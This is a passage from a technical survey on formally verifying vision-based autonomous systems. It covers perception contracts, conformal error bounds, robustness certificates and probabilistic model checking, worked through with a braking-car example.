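For the car, the abstraction function takes the state x of the road to "obstacle" if something is in the lane within 30 m and to "clear" otherwise. The car cannot compute this function, because it has only h(x, e), the output of its camera and network in environment e. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, replace camera and network with a simpler map M, which gives a set of possible outputs for each state. M is sound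 if

h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x and every environment e

Every run of the real system is then also a run of the system with M, so a proof that the system with M is safe also shows that the real system is safe. In the example, M(x) is {true} if there is an obstacle within 30 m. Otherwise it is {true, false}, because the planner may always brake. With this M, the soundness condition is exactly the perception assumption.

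Proving the condition requires a formal description of h. The network is a very long formula, but the camera's part of h, which maps physical scenes to images, has no formal definition. Hsieh and colleagues write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about" this map.

### Models of how the image forms

One response is to write down the missing map. In an ideal camera, an object of width w at distance d appears f·w/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a lorry 2.5 m wide appears 83 pixels wide at 30 m and 76 pixels wide at 33 m.

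Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, used a camera model to verify a network that lands an aircraft. They expressed the model as a neural network with hand-set weights and joined it to the landing network. The combined network maps the aircraft's state to a control action, so a verification tool can check statements about positions instead of pixels. The images were black and white, at 16 × 16 pixels. Hsieh and colleagues knew of no verified system with larger images, although the network in their own study takes images with 512 times as many pixels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, credit the landing model with strong guarantees, but point out that it took expertise to build, suits only one application and leaves out changes in the environment.

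A runway is a flat shape of known dimensions, so geometry can describe how it appears in images. Where geometry is not enough, a network can learn to generate the images. Sydney Katz and colleagues, whose work Hsieh and colleagues discuss, trained such a generator on runway images and verified it together with the network that interprets the images. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) is a later example of research on image models.

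A proof that uses an image model covers every position of the aircraft, not just the positions someone tested, but it adds the premise that the real camera produces only images the model can produce. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, question whether learned image models are valid in the real world. They add that geometric models cannot easily account for complications such as stray reflections in lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If a generator learned only from scenes with vehicles, a verifier might prove that a car's detector finds every obstacle in every image the generator can produce. That proof would not cover mattresses, because the generator never produces images of them.

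### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois leaves the image out of the proof. Its main tool is the perception contract, a stated bound on perception error that is sufficient for the closed-loop safety proof. Li and colleagues define it as a map M from the true state to a set of estimates that meets two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the perception module's actual estimate is in M(x).
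- Correctness: the system stays safe if it receives estimates from M(x), whichever ones they are.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible estimate, but then the estimate gives the planner no information. Restricting M(x) to the true value makes the planner safe, but no real network conforms to it.

In the running example, let the perception module output an estimated distance d̂ to the nearest obstacle in the lane, and assume that it never overestimates the true distance d by more than 3 m. The contract is then

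d̂ ≤ d + 3

If the designers make "obstacle_ahead" true whenever the estimated distance d̂ is at most 33 m, the symbol is true for every obstacle within 30 m, because d̂ is then at most 30 + 3. This is the premise of the original theorem, so the theorem still applies. The contract doesn't limit underestimates, since they only make the car brake early. A missed obstacle violates the contract, because an output of "nothing there" amounts to an infinite distance. If the module breaks the contract and overestimates by 5 m, the symbol first turns true at 28 m. The car then has 20.5 m left when the brakes act, and it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 20.5) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s.

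The planner can tolerate more error than this contract allows. When the obstacle is 10 m away, the car brakes for any estimate up to 33 m, so an overestimate of 23 m would be harmless. Hsieh and colleagues derive their contracts from the errors that the controller can tolerate.

### A contract for keeping in lane

Hsieh and colleagues' main example is a small electric vehicle in a simulator. A network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings, and the controller receives estimates of the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between its heading and the lane. They divided the possible positions and headings into a grid. In each cell, they used regression to find how the estimates relate to the true values on average, which allows for a consistent bias. They then drew a circle around that average, just small enough to exclude every estimate that would make the controller act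 unsafely, and found its radius by solving an optimisation problem about the controller and the vehicle's motion. The contract is therefore correct by construction, and they confirmed this by running a program verifier on C code for the controller.

To measure conformance, they generated at least 300 images for each cell, with three types of road and two kinds of light, and recorded the share of estimates that fell inside the circle. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about measured frequencies, the true share is at least the measured share minus √(ln 10 / 600) ≈ 0.062, with probability 0.9. Several of the 160 cells in the finest grid scored over 90%.

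The scores were lowest where the vehicle was safest, in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the tracking error never increase, and a vehicle with almost no error can meet that requirement only if its estimates are almost perfect. When they required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores in the middle disappeared. Low scores remained in two corners of the grid, where the vehicle really was in danger. A network's conformance thus depends partly on which safety property the engineers want to prove.

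The controller in this study acts ten times a second, so with a score of 90%, about one estimate a second would break the contract on average. A single bad estimate need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers that run. Each of the 160 lower limits may also be wrong with probability 0.1, so about 16 of them could be too high. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the score as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the relation between the simulated images and real conditions is unknown.

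### Contracts for landing and racing

Li and colleagues use data to determine the size of the contract, then search for conditions in which it is small enough. They study a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away. One network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to compute the aircraft's position and orientation. They describe the environment with two numbers, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

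Their algorithm samples states and environments and fits a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach given any estimates the contract allows. If all these states lie inside a safe corridor, the proof is complete. If at some moment they all lie outside it, the algorithm reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the starting positions into smaller sets, removes lighting conditions in which perception is poor, and fits a new contract.

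After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a range of lighting for which the proof succeeds, with a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in this range, and all of them stayed inside the corridor. In the lighting that the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 landings did not stay inside. Some of the removed conditions had looked harmless because the ambient light was close to normal, but glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. The algorithm found a counterexample for a second set of starting positions, and all 30 landings simulated there failed.

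They also analysed a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its perception was much more sensitive to the conditions, so they aimed for only 70% conformance. After 23 refinements, they measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights within the permitted range of fog and light were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

The theorem that extends the proof to the real system requires 100% conformance. Conformance was 92.4%, so the theorem does not apply, and one of the 30 simulated landings left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable, though it stayed in the corridor. The evidence that the aircraft lands safely therefore comes from the simulations, and 30 successes are not many. A system that failed one landing in ten would still complete all 30 safely about 4% of the time.

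The 92.4% is itself slightly uncertain, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a contract fixed before sampling, and this algorithm appears to fit the contract to the same samples that it counts. With up to 40,000 samples, the effect is probably small. More seriously, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the figure holds only if conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples. The study's most useful result may be its map of the lighting in which perception is good enough, but an aircraft could use that map only if it could measure the light and the angle of the sun.

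### Contracts in reverse

While driving, a car must infer the possible true distances to an obstacle from its estimate. Under the 3 m contract, an obstacle estimated to be 33 m away is at least 30 m away. Miao and colleagues, whose cruise control failed to detect a vehicle in bad weather, make the controller act on the most dangerous state that could have produced the estimate. The car in the example would again brake at an estimated 33 m.

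The experiments covered 54 simulated combinations of road, weather and controller. All were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the real networks. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the set of possible states did not always contain the true one, so the theorem did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

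In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) found that a minor change to the system can make such a set unreliable. They used a real quadcopter that estimated the position of a landing pad from camera images, while a small network computed a region that should contain the true position. If the region was too large, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that always acted on its estimate failed in 9 of 10. In tests, the region failed to contain the true position 0.19% of the time. This rate rose to as much as 11.05% when they changed the size of the camera's buffer, a software setting that delays its images. An engineer listing the conditions that affect perception may well overlook such a setting, even though they would probably include fog and darkness.

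### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability, and it needs no model of the network or the camera. Suppose engineers record 99 approaches to an obstacle and note the largest overestimate of distance in each. They sort the 99 numbers, and the 95th smallest is 3 m. If the next approach is of the same kind, its largest overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it is at most 3 m with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for N recorded errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The method requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the recorded errors and the new one is equally likely.

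The 95% guarantee is an average over all approaches, so it can still hold if one obstacle in 50 is a mattress and the network misses every mattress. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also takes a lot of data. For a rate of one in a million, engineers would have to record at least 999,999 approaches, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

Another difficulty is that each approach involves many images. Engineers could compute a separate bound for each time step and allow each one to fail 1% of the time. The chance that any of them fails is then at most the sum of these allowances, a result known as the union bound. Over 100 steps the sum is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 5%, they would have to allow only 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 recorded approaches and probably much wider bounds. They can avoid adding allowances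 by recording only the largest error in each approach, as in the example, but the planner then has to allow for the worst step's error at every step.

Waite and colleagues chose a compromise, based on the observation that perception error often depends on the state. Motion blur, for example, increases with speed. They divide the states into a few regions and compute one error bound for each, from the largest error in that region in each recorded run. The allowances then add up over regions instead of time steps, so with seven regions and a total of 5%, each region gets about 0.7%. A search algorithm places the region boundaries so that the error bounds are tight in the states the system visits most, especially those it visits early in a run, because early errors have more time to grow.

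Waite and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, a simulated problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first gain speed on the opposite slope. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the true velocity. They used the bounds to compute the positions that the car could reach at each of 90 steps, and proved that a run stays within these sets with a probability of at least 95%. With a single bound for all states, the largest set had a size of 0.939, almost the whole distance from start to goal. Using seven regions with separate bounds reduced this to 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds vary with time, though the computation took five times as long. They chose the regions using 500 recorded runs and computed the bounds from another 1,500, which avoids the problem of using the same samples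 for both.

### When the planner changes its own data

Exchangeability is difficult to achieve because the planner's actions affect what the camera records. If engineers record human drivers who start to brake 60 m from an obstacle, they will get few images taken at 15 m/s with an obstacle 33 m ahead. A bound from these recordings does not apply to a planner that keeps its speed until it is 33 m from the obstacle. Waite and colleagues avoid this mismatch by recording runs with the controller they verify.

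This requirement complicates the 3 m example. If the engineers measured the 3 m bound with a planner that brakes at an estimated 30 m, and then raised the threshold to 33 m, the new planner would brake earlier, which would change the images. Strictly, they would have to record new approaches, and if the new bound were 4 m, raise the threshold and record again. Waite and colleagues leave cases where the data come from another controller or a simulation to future work.

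### A network whose inputs have units

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, complete the kind of proof that the braking car lacks, for a network with only two inputs. Their example is a car on a straight road in a varying cross-wind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road, and a network uses the current reading y₁ and the previous one y₀ to compute a change u in sideways velocity. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 units. The proof requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre,

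|u + 2y₁ − y₀| < 1.25

The program rescales the readings from between −4 and 4 m to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. A network verifier works with the rescaled numbers, while the proof about the car is in metres. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to join such proofs. In their language, Vehicle, engineers write the requirement once, in metres, and a compiler translates it for the network verifier and for the theorem prover that checks the rest. The compiler also stores a fingerprint of the network's file, so if someone retrains the network, the proof fails until they verify the new version.

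To write a similar requirement for the braking car's detector, engineers would have to define which arrays of pixels show an obstacle within 30 m. They trained a network because they could not write that definition. Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle is not easy to apply to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria of correctness. Even in their own car example, they verify the network that controls the car, and their theorem assumes a limit of 0.25 on the sensor's error.

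### What is proved, estimated and assumed

| Method | Proved | Estimated from samples | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-formation model | Safety for every image the model can produce | Nothing for pure geometry; the model itself if it is learned | The real camera produces only such images |
| Perception contract | Safety if every estimate conforms | The share of estimates that conform | The remaining estimates do no harm, and conditions in use match the samples |
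| Conformal bound | Safety with a stated probability, if runs are exchangeable | The size of the bound | Exchangeability |
| Vehicle | The network meets its requirement, and the car stays on the road | Nothing | The limits on sensor error and wind |

The designers can prove that the braking car never hits a stationary obstacle as long as d̂ ≤ d + 3. They can estimate how often this inequality holds by recording approaches. But they have to assume that future approaches will resemble the recorded ones, and recording more approaches of the same kind does not test that assumption.

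## What local robustness certificates prove

The bounds on distance error in the previous section depend on recordings, because nobody can prove how a network responds to a physical road. A verifier can, however, prove how it responds to an array of pixels, which has an exact mathematical definition. A local robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output does not change within a given distance of one given input. For a network f and an image x, the property is

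f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

where xᵢ is a brightness between 0 and 1. If ε is 2/255, every pixel may change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Researchers call the set of all such images the ball around x, and ε its radius. Other measures of distance, such as the sum of all the changes, give balls of other shapes.

Researchers study this property because of adversarial examples. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, shows a red traffic light that a network classified as green after one pixel was changed. Testing cannot rule out such cases because there are too many images to check. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can take five levels, the ball contains more than 10^2000 images.

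### Bound propagation and branching

Take a toy detector that looks at two pixels and reports an obstacle if they are about equally bright. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and reports an obstacle if the score s = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. In the test image both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, so s is 0.3. The verifier has to show that s stays positive if each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

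Bound propagation computes the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the score is positive, because it allows both neurons to reach 0.2 at once, even though one of them is always zero.

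Branching splits the problem into cases, which rules out the impossible combination. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.1. The same bound holds if x₂ ≥ x₁, so the score is positive throughout the ball, which completes the certificate. With ε = 0.2, one pixel could rise to 0.7 while the other fell to 0.3. The score would then be −0.1, and the verifier would return that pair as a counterexample.

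Every neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Verifiers reduce the need to split into cases (branching) by bounding each neuron with a linear expression in the pixels instead of a fixed number. In the toy detector, h₁ is at most 0.1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 and h₂ is at most 0.1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2. The pixels cancel when these bounds are added, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.1, without branching. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on linear bounds with branching, computed on graphics processors.

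The resulting guarantee is deterministic, covering every image in the ball with no probability of failure, but it depends on the verifier's code being correct. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave wrong results or failed to supply a valid counterexample, one of them 55 times. Rounding also causes problems. The organisers found counterexamples that changed a network's answer on one machine but not on another. Their longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

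### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without analysing the network's interior. Developers add random noise to the image many times, classify each noisy copy with the network, and take a majority vote. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network on its own.

Suppose the noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network classifies a noisy copy as "obstacle" with probability p. If somebody alters the original image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Let r be the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Even if the network's answers are arranged in the worst possible way, the probability of "obstacle" is still at least

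Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half, so that "obstacle" still wins the vote, as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it. If the network labels 200 out of 200 noisy copies "obstacle", the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates limits for a probability from a count, puts p at 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.985 or more, with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.17 ≈ 0.54, which is a change of about 2.5 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over 3,072 values. If 2,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to 0.74.

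The guarantee therefore has a stated confidence, and at 95% about one certificate in twenty could overstate the system's robustness. Certificates can also be too conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the same σ and number of copies for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. The system's measured robustness to simulated attacks exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

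Smoothing works for a network of any design, but a car would have to run its detector hundreds of times per image. The network also has to remain accurate when noise is added to the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares older methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for changes that add up to 0.5 over the whole image. Networks trained without noise had certificates for the correct class on 10 to 13% of images, about what guessing would achieve. Training with noise raised this to between 56 and 70%. The paper's own method reaches 86%, but it replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so the figure applies to the real network only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

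### Certified accuracy

The definition of local robustness compares the network's outputs with one another, not with what is on the road. A detector that always outputs "no obstacle" satisfies it at every image and for every radius. If the car's detector misses a mattress in an image, a certificate for that image proves that it also misses the mattress in every slightly altered version.

Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, according to human labels, *and* for which a proof shows that the class is constant throughout the ball. This is better, but a single percentage can still mislead. In the invented example earlier, the detector faced 1,000 scenes, 100 of them with obstacles. A detector that always output "no obstacle" would have a certified accuracy of 90% on those 1,000 scenes at any radius, but 0% on the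 100 with obstacles, which are the ones that matter to the planner's proof.

The best recent figures for image classifiers come from networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 neural network verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives results for 10,000 test images per network. The table shows the network with the higher certified accuracy in each setting.

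| Images | ε | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The 66.0% certified accuracy comes from about 6,600 test images, around each of which the verifier proved that the predicted class is constant. The verifier did not check the labels, which people supplied. Any claim about other images is statistical. By Hoeffding's inequality, certified accuracy on new images from the same source is at least 65%, with probability 0.9. The test gives no figure for images from another source, such as a different camera.

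The table also shows that training for a larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network trained for 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The undecided cases matter less, because proving all of them robust would raise the certified share from 66.0% to at most 72.6%.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The first checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The neural network verification competition now allows 116 seconds for each check. In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions about various networks in the main part of the competition, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. It won again in 2026, when the runner-up was Vibecheck, a tool its developers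 built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 of the 3,618 questions. Some of those 18 allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values, so network size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The two vision transformers, a more modern design, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and are tested for robustness to changes of 1/255.

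The closest benchmark to a car's detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects. The verifier has to show that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The images are 52 pixels wide, too narrow to fit a lorry at 30 m, which is 83 pixels wide in the previous section's camera model.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

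A certificate is reassuring only if the correct class is the same throughout the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program took a digit, found a similar-looking image of a different digit, and shifted each pixel's value towards that image by up to 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then classified 100 images each, half of them unaltered.

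At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's 100 images and 88% of the handmade ones. They disagreed on almost none of the unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. On the program's images, it gave the original digit 96% of the time, roughly as the proof implied, but matched the people's labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, it matched their labels on 12%. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, meaning that the network's output stays the same when changes alter what the image shows.

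Training for robustness made the problem worse. On images where people had changed their answer at this radius, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Such networks can still do well on a standard test set because it lacks images like these. In this dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 do not affect that count.

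A radius of 0.4 is about 50 times the 2/255 in the table, but even a small certified radius can prevent a car's detector from distinguishing an obstacle from empty road if contrast is low. Suppose that in fog a grey mattress differs from the road behind it by at most 8 brightness steps. The images with and without the mattress are then within 8/255 of each other. If the detector is certified at this radius for the empty road, it must give both images the same answer, and one of those answers is wrong.

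A distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could keep a single example of each class and correctly classify every new image by its nearest example. Kwiatkowska describes an alternative definition of robustness that requires the network to agree with the true concept throughout the ball instead of staying constant. The planner needs this agreement, but a verifier could check it only with a formal definition of the concept.

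### The next image on the road

Even a correct certificate covers very little of a drive. At 15 m/s, a camera taking 30 images a second moves half a metre between images. A lorry 2.5 m wide grows from 83.3 to 84.7 pixels as its distance falls from 30 m to 29.5 m, so each edge shifts by about 0.7 pixels. If the lorry is white and the background dark, pixels along the edges change by far more than two brightness steps. The second image is therefore outside the ball around the first, even though the scene has barely changed.

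The perception assumption would follow if every image of an obstacle within 30 m lay in the ball around some image with a correct certificate. The moving lorry example suggests that even one approach to one vehicle would take a great many certificates, and other obstacles, such as mattresses, and conditions such as rain would require more. Engineers would also need to prove that the certificates covered every such image, which is the soundness problem again.

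### Certificates for rotation, light and camera movement

Researchers have tried to certify robustness to changes that really occur. They vary a few parameters, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of the light, instead of changing every pixel separately, and prove that the predicted class stays the same over a range of parameter values.

The toy detector shows why this can help. It tolerates arbitrary changes only below 0.15 per pixel. But if the light adds the same amount to both pixels, their difference does not change, so the detector passes for any increase that leaves the pixels below maximum brightness. For a rotation, a verifier can find each pixel's darkest and brightest values over the range of angles, then propagate those bounds as before. The range must exclude rotations that change the correct label, such as the half turn that makes a 6 into a 9.

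**Camera movement.** The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses dense 3D scans of rooms to compute what a camera would see from slightly different positions. Typical ranges are a shift of 0.01 mm, which the braking car covers in less than a millionth of a second, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. To keep the questions simple, the benchmark lets each pixel vary independently within its own range. This adds combinations that no camera position would produce and makes the proofs harder than necessary.

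One benchmark joins a digit classifier to a learned generator that slants the digits, and the verifier checks every slanted version within a range.

Another benchmark resembles the running example. A generator network draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, using four other numbers for the rest of the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must show that for a small range of requested distances, the estimates stay within a slightly wider range. This has the same form as the contract d̂ ≤ d + 3, with metres on both sides, but d is now the distance requested from the generator. If the generator drew vehicles too small and the second network had learned to expect this, the proof would succeed, but the estimates on a real road could be wrong.

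These certificates cover more meaningful changes than pixel-based certificates do, but their reliability depends on the accuracy of the scan or generator, as with the image models in the previous section. That dependence seems worth accepting for rotation and uniform brightness, where the model is simple and engineers can test it separately. It is harder to judge for a generator, which may make the same kinds of errors as the detector.

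### What certificates can contribute

Kwiatkowska, who works on verification, calls robustness certification a crucial part of safety assurance. She also says that methods should ideally handle semantic changes rather than pixel changes, and that verification must be part of a wider validation process. On this view, certificates are still useful despite the objections above, but they should not be used alone.

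Suppose sensor noise alters each pixel in a camera image by at most one brightness step, so that two images of the same unchanged scene differ by at most two steps per pixel. If a correctly labelled image of a lorry has a certificate at 2/255, which covers changes of up to two steps, noise of this size cannot make the detector miss the lorry in that scene. Engineers can then rule out such noise as a cause of wrong symbols for that scene, which they could not do with any finite number of repeated photographs.

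The certificate is then one premise, along with measurements that support the limit on noise, evidence that the tested scenes resemble the road, and a proof about the planner. Sasaki (2026) describes a similar division between two competitions. VNN-COMP covers properties of networks in isolation, while a category of the ARCH competition covers how a machine behaves over time with a network in its control loop. Engineers can also use certificates to sort a detector's outputs into more and less reliable groups.

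Failed proofs may be at least as useful as successful ones. A counterexample is a specific image on which the detector changes its answer, so an engineer can look at it and decide which answer is right. If the altered image still plainly shows a lorry and the symbol has turned false, the engineer has found a miss without waiting for one on the road.

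## Detector confidence as a probability in model checking

The theorem about the braking car covers only detectors that never miss an obstacle, and every real detector misses some. If a detector finds, say, 95% of obstacles, engineers can use probabilistic model checking to find how likely a collision is. This technique automatically computes the probability that a random process satisfies a temporal property, such as "the car eventually hits the lorry".

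### Computing the chance of a collision

The random process is usually a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each other state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the process got there.

Suppose the car's detector can now report obstacles more than 30 m away, and the car brakes as soon as it does. The car travels at 15 m/s and takes an image every half second, or every 7.5 m, so it photographs a stalled lorry from 46, 38.5 and 31 m. The car stops in time if the detector finds the lorry in any of these images. If it misses all three, the next image comes at 23.5 m, and the car hits the lorry at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 16) = √65, or about 8 m/s.

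The Markov chain has a state for each of the three distances, plus "stops" and "collides". From each distance, the car moves to "stops" with probability 0.95 and to the next distance with probability 0.05. From 31 m, a miss leads to "collides". Let p(s) be the probability of a collision from state s. It is 1 for "collides", 0 for "stops", and otherwise

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over every possible next state s′

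So p is 0.05 at 31 m, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 at 38.5 m, and 0.05 × 0.0025 = 0.000125 at 46 m, or one in 8,000. In larger models, where the process can return to earlier states, programs such as PRISM and Storm solve these equations together.

### Two conditional probabilities

The only number this model needs from perception is 0.95, the probability of the detector's output given the true state of the road. A confidence score estimates the reverse, the probability of the state given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

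P(obstacle, given the symbol) = P(symbol, given an obstacle) × P(obstacle) / P(symbol)

The invented detector from the discussion of correlation found 95 of 100 obstacles and raised 34 false alarms in 900 other scenes, so the probability of an obstacle given the symbol was 74%. That figure depends on how common obstacles are, called the base rate. The table shows the effect of changing the base rate while keeping the detector the same. The last column gives the collision probability an engineer would get by mistakenly using the third column as the detection rate. The correct value is 0.000125 in every row.

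| Scenes with an obstacle | Symbol true, given an obstacle | Obstacle, given a true symbol | Mistaken collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (a test track) | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.00000009 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.018 |
| 0.1% (a quiet road) | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.93 |

The mistake can make the car look far more dangerous than it is, or more than a thousand times safer.

An engineer who knows the base rate can convert between the probability of an obstacle when the symbol is true and the detection rate. At a base rate of 10%, the symbol is true in 12.9% of scenes, so the detection rate is 0.736 × 0.129 / 0.1 = 0.95. The engineer can also adjust a score for a new base rate by scaling its odds by the change in the odds of an obstacle. When obstacles go from 1 scene in 10 to 1 in 1,000, their odds fall from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111. Dividing the score's odds of 95:34 by 111 gives a probability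 of about 0.025, as in the table. The adjustment works only if obstacles and look-alikes still set off the detector at the same rates.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its outputs with a score near 0.8 are correct. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard check, which sorts outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average score. The usual error measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. If one bin holds 800 outputs with an average score of 0.95 and 90% accuracy, and another holds 200 with an average score of 0.60 and 70% accuracy, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 ×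 0.10 = 0.06.

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues write in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024) that a network's raw scores are typically poor estimates of the true probabilities. They correct the scores with temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017. It divides the network's logits, the values that are converted to probabilities, by a single number chosen on separate data. With two classes and a divisor of 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9:1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3:1).

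A detector can have a low overall calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated in particular conditions. Suppose a detector is right on 98% of images by day and 50% at night, and one image in six is taken at night. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 5/6 + 0.50 × 1/6 = 0.90. If it gives every output a score of 0.90, its calibration error is zero, yet the score is 0.08 too low by day and 0.40 too high at night. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because it gives equal scores the same new value.

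Using the detector's overall rate of 0.90 can make the collision estimate much too low. If the two accuracies are also the shares of obstacles that the detector finds, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.02³ = 0.000008 by day and 0.5³ = 0.125 at night. If one approach in six happens at night, the average is about 0.021. A model that uses the overall rate gives 0.1³ = 0.001, about a twentieth of that.

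### Misses in a row

The figure of 0.000125 for the stalled lorry is correct only if the misses are independent, but the three images show the same lorry at half-second intervals. If the detector missed it at 46 m because of glare or an unusual paint scheme, it will probably miss it again at 38.5 m. In the extreme case, the detector either finds a given obstacle in every image or never finds it. It still misses 5% of obstacle images, but the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05, which is 400 times as high. If 80% of misses are followed by another miss in the next image, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032.

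The designers could add states to the Markov chain for a lorry that the detector cannot recognise. The chain would enter these states with probability 0.05 at the start and leave them only through a collision. To choose between the chains with and without these states, the designers need recordings of whole approaches, because a test set of separate images gives the same miss rate in both cases.

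### Error rates for an aircraft on a taxiway

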